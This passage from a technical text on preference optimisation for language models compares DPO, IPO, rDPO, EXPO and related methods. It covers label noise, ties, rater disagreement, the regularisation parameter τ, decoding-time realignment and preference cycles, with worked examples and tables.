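The advantage of rDPO is much smaller in a newer test on safety data. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 comparisons of safer and less safe answers, and flipped the labels on up to 30% of them. They report a win rate judged by GPT-4.1 mini and the share of answers that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, flags as unsafe. Before training on this data, the model had a win rate of 40.2%, and MD-Judge flagged 73.3% of its answers as unsafe.

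| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 | 42.2 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Dr.DPO trains against a pessimistic reweighting of the comparisons. CompassDPO, the researchers' own method, limits the influence of comparisons with an unusually high loss and mixes in the reversed label for a few that contradict what the policy has learned so far. Most of the difference between these methods and DPO is present without any flips, although the researchers present the results as evidence of robustness to flips. DPO loses 2.4 points of win rate between the first column and the second, and CompassDPO loses 4.8. The difference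 without flips may be because the original labels contain errors, or because Dr.DPO and CompassDPO train better on this dataset.

These numbers also fit poorly with earlier work, cited in *ROPO* (2024), reporting that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noise and that ten more points of noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30%. In the safety test, the first ten points of flips raised DPO's win rate slightly, from 44.2% to 45.1%, although the share of unsafe answers also rose by nearly four points. How much noise hurts seems to depend heavily on the dataset and the metric.

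Random flips can be fairly harmless, for a theoretical reason given in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). If flips are independent of the features of the responses, and those features are Gaussian, DPO still learns the right direction on average. Correcting for flips can then improve only the size and calibration of the scores. This extends to many pairs the single-pair case, in which flips move p towards one half without crossing it. In the paper's synthetic tests, the relative error of its method still rises from 0.285 at 20% flips to 0.612 at 40%. A method that assumes a flip rate does almost as well, with errors of 0.289 and 0.634.

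Real mistakes are probably harder to correct. A rater who is fooled by confident answers makes the same error repeatedly, and no formula with a single ε removes it. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse two sources of noise, mislabelling and uncertainty. They study training that stops after a finite number of steps, which is closer to practice than training to an exact optimum.

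Cao and colleagues mostly tested RE-PO on existing labels, without adding flips. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% with DPO, 28.1% with rDPO, 29.7% with label smoothing and 35.5% with RE-PO. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO's gain over DPO was smaller, from 40.8% to 44.1%. The Mistral gain depends on how the starting reliability is set. It is seven points at 0.9, but between two and three at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

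### When raters can call it a tie

Part of the contradiction in a dataset comes from forcing a choice between two actions that a rater finds equally good. If the interface allows ties, the question is what to do with them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with one of two older models that have a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, a has to win by a margin α > 0:

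P(a beats b) = σ(τh − α), P(b beats a) = σ(−τh − α),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. A label that records a tie adds a loss that is lowest at h = 0, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference odds.

Suppose 40% of raters prefer a, 10% prefer b and 50% call it a tie. Setting the two win probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1 and eliminating α gives τh = ½[log(0.4/0.6) − log(0.1/0.9)] ≈ 0.90.

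| Treatment of ties | Factor on the reference odds at τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 |
| Rao–Kupper, with α fitted to the data | 2.4 |
| Half a win for each action | 1.9 |

Dropping the ties leaves the same 80% preference as before, but discards the fact that half the raters had no preference. The half-win rule of Christiano and colleagues keeps that information, but can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one that splits raters evenly. A model with ties can, because α is large for the first pair and small for the second. The resulting policy is the reference policy in both cases.

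### Error or disagreement

An 80% share for action a can come from a population in which everybody prefers a but mislabels the pair a fifth of the time. It can also come from a population of two groups with opposite preferences, one four times as large as the other, who make no mistakes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over a randomly chosen human, so both populations have the same preference probability, and every method based on it returns the same policy for both.

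The best policy is different for the two populations. In the careless population, b is a mistake and the policy should avoid it. In the divided population, a fifth of the users want b, and the corrections from the last few pages make the policy worse for them. With ε = 0.2, for example, rDPO turns the 80% share for a into an estimated true preference of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1 and drops b altogether.

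With RE-PO, if every rater labels the pair and has a separate reliability, the best fit gives the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority a reliability of 0. The method then counts the minority's votes for b as votes for a. Repeating the two steps to convergence, starting from a reliability of 0.9 for every rater, produces this fit.

Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people, where RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. RE-PO gave most of these people a high reliability and a minority a low one. Some of that minority may have been careless, and some may have had different preferences. The higher win rate doesn't distinguish the two groups, because AlpacaEval 2 uses a single judge and doesn't measure whether the model got worse for the minority.

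Agreement between raters, the usual measure of data quality, doesn't show which of the two populations produced the labels either. Two randomly chosen labels on the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% for both populations at p = 0.8. The 112 to 28 split between versions 2 and 1 in Bradley's taste test also gives 68%. If a flip rate of 20% to 40% were the only source of contradiction on an otherwise clear pair, agreement would lie between 68% and 52%. An agreement rate of 68% is therefore compatible with either a fifth of the labels being wrong or none.

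Asking the same person twice helps distinguish carelessness from disagreement between groups. Careless raters repeat their answer only 68% of the time, while members of the two groups always do. Bradley could test whether the two pork judges disagreed because each had judged every pair five times, which a single label per person would not have allowed.

Comparing more actions doesn't remove the problem if each person still judges only one pair. If half of a population ranks three actions a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if the halves rank them b, a, c and c, a, b, but the compromise that nobody puts last is b in the first population and a in the second. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the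 example, comparisons of all three pairs by the same consistent person would also be enough, since together they give a ranking.

Several methods try to serve hidden or known groups separately. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes EM-DPO, which learns the distribution of preference types and a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO, which then chooses a policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. On the divided pair, if people get 1 for their preferred action and 0 for the other, the min-max policy picks each action half the time, regardless of the size of the groups. Average satisfaction is then 0.5, compared with 0.8 for always picking a. Whether that is fair or wasteful is a value judgement, which can't be settled by a loss function.

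### What a pooled policy can cost

With more than two actions, pooled training favours whatever has the highest average win rate. For IPO this is true by definition. For Bradley–Terry scores it holds if raters compare every pair equally often, because an action with more wins then gets a higher score. (Voting theorists know this way of ranking options as the Borda count. It can rank actions even when individually consistent raters add up to a cycle.)

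A win rate measures how many people prefer an action, but not how strongly. If 60% of users very slightly prefer action a and 40% enormously prefer action b, a wins the comparison even though b gives more satisfaction on average. If raters always report their preference correctly, there is no limit to how much worse a can be on average, because the 60% may be almost indifferent and will still report that they prefer a.

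When raters are inconsistent, the label counts contain some information about how strongly they prefer one action to the other. Suppose each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each action and picks a over b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))), where κ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. People who barely prefer a then pick it only slightly more than half the time.

Suppose the pooled labels favour a, and the policy always picks it. A person who prefers a by an amount d adds at most κd/4 to its lead over one half, because the logistic curve is steepest at zero. A person who prefers b by d subtracts at least d tanh(κ/2)/2, because the curve bends and so lies above the straight line from d = 0 to d = 1. Since a is ahead, the additions outweigh the subtractions. The average utility of b can therefore exceed that of a by at most a factor of

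κ / (2 tanh(κ/2)).

This is 1.08 for κ = 1, about 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10. For large κ it is close to κ/2.

The bound is nearly attainable. Suppose κ = 10, 91% of people assign utility 0.02 to a and 0 to b, and the other 9% assign 0 to a and 1 to b. Then a receives just over half the labels, so a policy trained on enough labels with a small enough τ almost always picks a. But the average utility is 0.018 for a and 0.09 for b, about five times as high.

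## Three actions in a consistent order

Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. The data have no cycle and no missing pair, so any odd behaviour comes from the training method. With a large τ, training should return the reference policy. The right result for a small τ is less obvious, because researchers disagree about which policy is best even when the data are clean.

### One label per pair

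The smallest such dataset has three comparisons: (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on it in a simulation, using a policy that was a softmax over three adjustable numbers. They ran the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps on batches of nine comparisons, drawn with replacement, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

DPO converged to always choosing action a for every τ tested, with almost no variation between seeds. No finite scores fit these labels, so τ loses its effect, as it did with two actions. IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

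IPO's exact policy is easy to derive. Its loss would be zero if all three log-ratio gaps equalled 1/(2τ), but gaps add up along chains, so two neighbouring gaps of 1/(2τ) force h(a, c) to be 1/τ. The best compromise has the same gap u between a and b as between b and c. The loss is then

2(u − 1/(2τ))² + (2u − 1/(2τ))²,

which is lowest at u = 1/(3τ). The average win rates give the same answer. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, they are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and neighbours differ by 1/3.

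| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

These values assume a uniform reference. With only a and b in the dataset, the gap between them at τ = 1 was 0.5. Adding c shrinks it to 0.33, even though the label on a and b hasn't changed. In a consistent ranking of n actions, the gap between neighbouring actions is 1/(nτ), so with ten actions and τ = 1 the top action gets a probability of 15%, compared with 10% under the reference. A value of τ that works for short lists may keep the policy far too close to the reference on long ones.

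### Known preference probabilities

DPO has a finite solution only if raters sometimes disagree. Hu and colleagues generate this disagreement from a policy that picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They set the probability that a beats b to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), and do the same for the other pairs. Raters then prefer a to b 67% of the time, b to c 75% of the time and a to c 86% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences exactly, with scores log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1.

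With a uniform reference and labels in these proportions, DPO's probabilities are proportional to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each raised to the power 1/τ. IPO instead uses the average win rates of 0.67, 0.53 and 0.30.

| Method | τ | a | b | c | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
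| IPO | 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

At the same τ, DPO moves the policy much further from the reference than IPO does. At τ = 1, DPO's KL divergence from the reference is about 17 times IPO's, and IPO needs a τ of about 0.21 to match it. At τ = 0.1, DPO picks action a 99.9% of the time and IPO picks it 80% of the time. An experiment that runs both methods at the same τ is therefore also comparing policies at different distances from the reference.

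### Two meanings of "optimal policy"

As τ goes to zero, both methods put all their weight on action a. That policy has the highest expected score, and no other policy beats it. Raters prefer it to random draws from the 0.6/0.3/0.1 policy 59% of the time, counting identical actions as half a win.

Hu and colleagues argue that a different policy is usually the better goal. They call a policy BT-optimal if its probabilities match the preferences, so that for every pair

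P(a beats b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)).

Only the policy with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfies this here. In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues had used the same term more loosely, for any policy that puts the actions in the right order. Every policy in the table above meets that looser definition.

Their argument for matching is that it gives variety. Suppose people like two answers almost equally and strongly dislike a third. A matching policy gives the first two about equally often and rarely gives the third, while a policy that maximises the score always gives the slightly better one. Matching is attractive if the disagreement reflects different tastes, but if it reflects rating errors, a matching policy gives worse answers by design.

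Matching also works badly when there are many unpopular actions. If sixty actions replace c, each as unpopular as c was, raters still prefer a to each of them 86% of the time. But the matching policy picks one of the sixty 87% of the time, because each has a sixth of a's probability and there are sixty of them. A language model can produce far more bad responses than good ones. The reference policy normally keeps the bad ones rare, but a policy that exactly matches preferences ignores the reference policy.

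### The weak and strong interpolation criteria

Hu and colleagues define two criteria for a loss, one for each meaning. Both require the learned policy to approach the reference at the upper end of τ's range and to move between the two end points for values of τ in between. At the lower end, the strong interpolation criterion requires the matching policy, while the weak criterion requires the policy that always picks the top action. No loss can meet both criteria unless the matching policy always picks one action.

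IPO meets the weak criterion, as does DPO when no preference is unanimous. Neither meets the strong one. Hu and colleagues prove that the same is true of a whole family of losses, which depend on the policy only through

u = M(π(w)/π₀(w)) − M(π(l)/π₀(l)),

where M is any increasing function and the loss as a function of u has a single valley. With M as the logarithm, u is the log-ratio gap. The family includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO, a variant that replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance.

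For the logarithm, the proof starts from the gap B that minimizes the loss at a given τ. The learned odds of a against b are the reference odds times exp(B). If B stays finite as τ goes to zero, these odds still depend on the reference, but the matching policy does not. If B becomes infinite, the odds no longer depend on the reference, but the probability of one of the two actions goes to zero.

This result can look wrong when the reference is uniform. In the table, DPO at τ = 1 gives exactly the matching policy, so if τ is restricted to values of 1 and above, DPO moves from the matching policy toward the reference as τ increases. IPO at τ = 0.21 also matches to two decimals, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

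The coincidence disappears with the reference policy from Hu and colleagues' test, which picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At τ = 1, DPO then gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. DPO gets the odds of a against b right only at τ = 1, and the odds of a against c right only at τ ≈ 1.63, so no value of τ gives the matching policy.

### Prompts where the reference is already right

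A model uses one τ for many prompts, and its reference policy may match the preferences on some prompts but not on others. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in this family can improve the policy on prompts where it doesn't match the preferences without making it worse on some prompts where it does.

Suppose two prompts have two actions each, and two thirds of raters prefer a on both. The reference policy picks a two thirds of the time on the good prompt, which is right, but only one third of the time on the bad prompt. The loss on each prompt depends only on u and the share of raters who prefer a, so the best u is the same for both. Improving the policy on the bad prompt requires a nonzero u, which also moves the policy away from the correct rate on the good prompt.

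With DPO, both prompts have their reference odds multiplied by 2^(1/τ).

| τ | good prompt, probability of a | bad prompt, probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

At τ = 0.5, the bad prompt is exactly right, while the good prompt has gone from 0.67 to 0.89. IPO gives the same values for both prompts at τ ≈ 0.12. Choosing another loss from the family changes the τ you need but not the trade-off.

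The proof assumes that at least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability. It would fail if, for example, raters split evenly on every good prompt, because DPO doesn't change the policy on those prompts.

Whether the good prompt gets worse also depends on what "optimal" means. If a is the better action, raising its probability from 0.67 to 0.89 is an improvement. The two-stage objective starts from the reference and uses the scores to move away from it, so it counts the preferences twice when the reference already reflects them. This is a problem if the goal is to match the preference probabilities, but not if it is to choose the best action.

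### Explicit preference optimisation

To get matching probabilities, Hu and colleagues propose explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), which comes in two versions. The compositional version minimises

average of log(1 + π(l)/π(w)) over the comparisons + τ KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-loss with log π(a) as the score. It does not depend on the reference, and the matching policy minimises it. The second term is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. Estimating it requires only samples from the reference, so training does not need to sample from the policy as it changes and can use unlabelled prompts.

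The regression version compares preferences directly. Write m(w, l) = π(w)/(π(w) + π(l)) for the preference that the policy implies, and m₀(w, l) for the one that the reference implies. The loss is

Σ (m(w, l) − [τ m₀(w, l) + 1 − τ])², with τ between 0 and 1.

As in IPO, a label of 1 replaces the unknown preference probability. If a is preferred to b in a fraction p of the labels, the average target for m(a, b) is τ m₀(a, b) + (1 − τ)p.

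With two actions, both versions simply average the raters' share and the reference probability. The compositional one gives

π(a) = (p + τπ₀(a)) / (1 + τ),

and the regression one gives τπ₀(a) + (1 − τ)p. The average of two thirds and two thirds is two thirds, so the good prompt above stays where it is for every τ. The bad prompt rises from 0.33 to 0.50 at τ = 1 in the compositional version.

EXPO ends at the matching policy because of its first term. Reversing the KL divergence would not have been enough by itself. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives π(a) = τπ₀(a)/(C − s(a)) as the policy that maximises the expected score minus τ KL(π₀ ‖ π), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. As τ goes to zero, C approaches the highest score and the probability of the top action again approaches one.

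#### Tests with three actions

Hu and colleagues tested extreme values of τ with the 0.6/0.3/0.1 preferences and the 0.4/0.4/0.2 reference. At τ = 0.00001, compositional EXPO converged to the matching policy, while DPO, IPO and f-DPO converged to always choosing a. At τ = 100, all four methods stayed at the reference. The exact solutions at τ = 1, with equal weight on the three pairs, show what happens between these extremes.

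| Loss | τ towards infinity (a / b / c) | τ = 1 | τ towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 / 0.05 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| IPO | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.16 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |

A second simulation had a good prompt, where the reference policy equalled the matching policy, and a bad one. EXPO preserved the policy on the good prompt for every τ and improved it on the bad prompt over a wide range of τ. With the other losses, the policy on the good prompt moved further from the target as τ fell.

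The choice of bad prompt makes this test harsher on DPO and IPO than it looks. The matching policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Raters are indifferent between a and c, so DPO and IPO keep the reference odds of three to one between them, when the odds should be even. The reference already gives b the correct 20%, and both methods can only lower it. Neither method can therefore improve on the reference for this prompt, whatever τ is, whereas DPO can reach the target exactly on the two-action bad prompt above.

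#### Tests with language models

Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, for one epoch on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with the raters' preferred answers in the test set. Both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

EXPO's answers were also slightly more varied than DPO's, as you would expect from a loss designed for matching. Over 25 sampled answers per prompt, self-BLEU, which measures how much the answers overlap, was 0.93 for DPO, 0.90 for compositional EXPO and 0.88 for the regression version. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.33, in the same order.

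On AlpacaEval 2, regression EXPO and DPO had almost the same raw win rate with Llama-3-8B, 14.64% and 14.62%. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 20.3% for EXPO, 16.7% for DPO, and 13.3% for IPO.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the end points. In the Pythia test, DPO and IPO both ran at τ = 0.1, but the same τ can put them at very different distances from the reference. EXPO ran at 0.2 or 0.05, depending on the version. A more convincing test would vary τ for every method and compare win rates at equal KL divergence. Each dialogue also has only one label. The matching policy for a single unanimous pair always picks the winner, so the two criteria have the same end point unless the network learns intermediate preferences by generalising across prompts.

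### Changing τ after training

Trying several values of τ normally means training several models. For policies with the closed form, one is enough. Suppose you have the policy π for τ and want the one for τ/k, for some k of zero or more. The new probabilities are proportional to π₀(a) exp(s(a)/τ)^k. The closed form for π says that exp(s(a)/τ) = Z π(a)/π₀(a), and Z^k is the same for every action, so it disappears when you rescale. The new policy is therefore proportional to

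π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a))^k = π(a)^k π₀(a)^(1−k).

Liu, Guo and colleagues derive this formula in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) and use it to adjust a model while it generates text. The formula gives the reference policy at k = 0 and the trained policy at k = 1. When k is above 1, it extrapolates to a smaller τ than the one used in training. Applied to DPO's 0.60/0.30/0.10, the formula exactly reproduces the earlier table's rows for τ = 2 (with k = 0.5) and τ = 0.5 (with k = 2).

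IPO has the same closed form with win rates as scores, so applying the formula with k = 10 to its policy at τ = 1 gives its policy at τ = 0.1. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. If you round the τ = 1 policy to 0.39/0.34/0.27 before applying the formula, you get 0.78/0.20/0.02 instead of 0.80/0.18/0.02. The formula doesn't apply to EXPO, whose policies don't have this form. It doesn't help with exact DPO on one-sided labels either, because an action with probability zero stays at zero for every positive k.

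#### Why it is approximate for language models

For a language model, rescaling would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each model produces a list of numbers called logits, one per possible next token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Mixing the probabilities geometrically is the same as averaging the logits:

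softmax(k × trained logits + (1 − k) × reference logits).

This takes little compute, but it rescales after every token instead of once per response, which is not equivalent. Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with reference probability 0.5. A is followed by X or Y with equal probability, and B has only one continuation. Training multiplies the weights of AX, AY and B by 3, 1 and 2 respectively.

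| Policy | AX | AY | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Trained | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Exact formula, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| One token at a time, k = 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Training left the first token at 50/50, so the token-by-token version also leaves it there. The exact policy starts with A more often because a smaller τ gives more weight to the excellent continuation AX. A real model has a further error because training only approximates the closed form.

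The approximation worked well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts at τ = 0.1, then used values of k from 0.5 to 10 to imitate values of τ from 0.2 to 0.01. They also retrained the model from scratch at these values of τ. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the adjusted and retrained models had similar win rates, even in the extrapolated range. In both sets of models, some smaller values of τ beat the original 0.1.

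Strong extrapolation can still ruin the text. With k = 10, the chat model Zephyr-7B refused a request for help with a fake credit card, but its sentences were garbled. In another test, a model had to rewrite arguments without adding anything. Setting k = 2 removed invented content, but k = 5 led to verbatim copying and stray symbols.

Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising values of τ and then retraining only with those values.

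*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the doubled computation by training a single model to imitate the mixture. The mixture combined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the reference, with a trained version of it that reasons more briefly. Accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems rose from 80.2% for the reference to 85.2% at k = 1.5, but was only 81.6% at k = 10. Responses became steadily shorter, from 4,699 tokens for the reference to 2,713 at k = 10.

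They also compared ordinary DPO with the two-model mixture at k = 2, which imitates half the original τ. The table gives percentage win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates adjusted for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, k = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
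| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |

The two larger models improved on both benchmarks, which suggests that the original τ was too conservative for these judges. The results for the small models are mixed and may contain a mistake. Zhu and colleagues list identical AlpacaEval 2 results for both at k = 2 (4.50% adjusted and 4.97% raw), which is unlikely for two different models.

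## A cycle fitted with scores

Suppose a dataset has three labels: a over b, b over c, and c over a. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list this dataset and a consistent one, whose third label is a over c instead, but they ran their experiment only on the consistent one. The exact solutions for the cycle are short enough to derive here.

Log-ratio gaps add up along chains, so around the loop

h(a, b) + h(b, c) + h(c, a) = 0.

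The IPO loss is the sum of (h − 1/(2τ))² over the three labels, where h is the gap for each label. Expanding it gives the sum of h², minus 1/τ times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant. The gaps around the cycle sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes and the loss is lowest when every gap is zero. The DPO loss −log σ(τh) is convex in h, so its sum over the three labels is lowest when the gaps are equal, which means they are all zero. Both methods therefore return the reference policy for every τ.

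The consistent dataset differs only in the label on a and c. DPO trained on it always picks a, regardless of the reference policy. When that one label out of three is reversed, DPO reproduces the reference policy.

As with an evenly split pair, more copies of the same labels change nothing. The policy keeps the reference odds of a against c, although every rater who compared the two preferred c. (Treating the comparisons as a game would give each action a third.)

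### An uneven cycle

Now suppose a beats b in 90% of labels, b beats c in 60% and c beats a in 70%, with equally many labels on each pair. No set of scores can match all three percentages, but the Bradley–Terry fit no longer gives the three actions equal scores.

When pairs are sampled evenly, the fitted scores rank the actions by their win totals, which are 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 for a, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for c, and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for b. Action a ranks first even though c beats a. Its score is 0.14 higher than c's and 0.69 higher than b's.

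| Pair | Share of labels | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 67% |
| b over c | 60% | 37% |
| c over a | 70% | 47% |

The fitted scores contradict the majority preference on two of the three pairs. They rank the actions a, c, b, which agrees with 53% of the labels. The order c, a, b would agree with 67%.

With a uniform reference, the policies are:

| Method | τ | a | b | c |
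|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Both | towards zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So τ moves the policy between the reference and a single action, as intended. But it's not obvious that this action should be a, since a policy that always picks c beats it 70% of the time. IPO has the same problem even though it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, because it also ranks actions by average win rate.

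Action a's lead also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare each pair containing c twice as often as they compare a with b, with no change in their preferences, the average win rates for IPO become 0.500 for a, 0.450 for b and 0.525 for c. Action c then ranks first under both IPO and DPO.

The choice of scoring rule also affects which action ranks first. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats several rules as special cases of one framework for ranking language models. One is the average win rate, or Borda score. Another is rank centrality, which is based on a process that repeatedly switches between actions, moving to each alternative with a probability proportional to how often raters prefer it to the current one. An action's score is the share of time the process spends on it in the long run. For the uneven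 cycle, the scores are 0.33 for a, 0.29 for b and 0.38 for c, so rank centrality puts c first, while the average win rate puts a first. Frauen and colleagues point out that no ranking rule is best in every respect.

### The four-action table

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do test a cycle in a larger example. Each entry is the probability that the row's action beats the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
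|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Action 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Action 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Actions 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and action 4 beats each of them 75% of the time. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1, IPO picks action 4 and DPO picks action 1. It attributes DPO's choice to action 1 beating action 2 with probability 0.99, which heavily skews the result towards action 1.

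The exact solutions for the printed table, with evenly sampled pairs and a uniform reference, do not agree with this.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other three | 1.49 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Bradley–Terry score | −0.02 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.83 |
| DPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

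Both losses rank action 4 first, DPO by a wider margin than IPO. You can check the scores by adding up the predictions for each action. For action 1, the sum is σ(0.52) + σ(0.26) + σ(−0.85) ≈ 1.49, as required.

Changing the 0.99 wouldn't help. Even if action 1 always beat action 2, it would have 1.5 wins and action 4 would have 2.25. No table could make the two methods rank the actions differently under these conditions, because both rank them by total wins.

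The explanation would make more sense for an objective that averages the log-odds directly. The general family of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues includes such an objective, but it is equivalent to DPO only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, which it doesn't here. The log-odds averaged over all four opponents are 0.60 for action 1 and 0.82 for action 4, so action 4 still ranks first, but replacing the 0.99 entry with one above about 0.996 would put action 1 first.

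The exact DPO solution at τ = 10 is 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.27, which is very close to uniform. This is a second mismatch with the paper, which reports that DPO fails to stay close to the uniform policy when regularisation is strong.

The cause of the published result is unclear. Uneven sampling could produce it, but action 1 would come first only if raters compared actions 1 and 2 more than about 22 times as often as each other pair. Training on a small, uneven sample of labels could explain both mismatches, because DPO has no finite fit if action 1 never loses in the sample. A misprint in the table is also possible. Whatever the cause, the example doesn't show that DPO and IPO produce policies that favor different actions when preferences cycle.

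### How consistent raters produce a cycle

A cycle in the pooled data doesn't mean that anyone is confused. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the standard example, known as the Condorcet paradox. Three equally large groups of raters rank the actions as follows:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Every rater has a clear favourite, but the pooled labels have the same symmetry as the three-label cycle, so DPO and IPO return the reference policy.

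A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle. The shares of raters who agree with each preference therefore add up to at most 2, which limits how strong the cycle can be. The three groups above reach this limit.

The uneven cycle exceeds the limit of 2, since 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2. If the same people judged every pair, at least a fifth of them must have given cyclic answers. In the four-action table, the loop through actions 1, 2 and 3 adds up to 2.49, so under the same condition at least 49% must have done so. Random mislabelling can't explain the excess, because it moves every share towards one half.

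The other possibility is that different people judged different pairs. If the raters who compared c with a cared about tone and those who compared a with b cared about accuracy, the shares can take any values. Preference datasets for language models often have a single label per prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

### When scores can represent the majority

So far, "no score fits" has meant that Bradley–Terry scores don't reproduce the preference probabilities. Liu and colleagues use a much weaker standard. They say scores capture a set of preferences if, whenever more than half of raters prefer one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score, by any margin.

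When no pair of responses is tied, scores that agree with every majority preference exist if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, each response in it would need a score higher than its own. If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others. That response gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining responses scores the rest in descending order.

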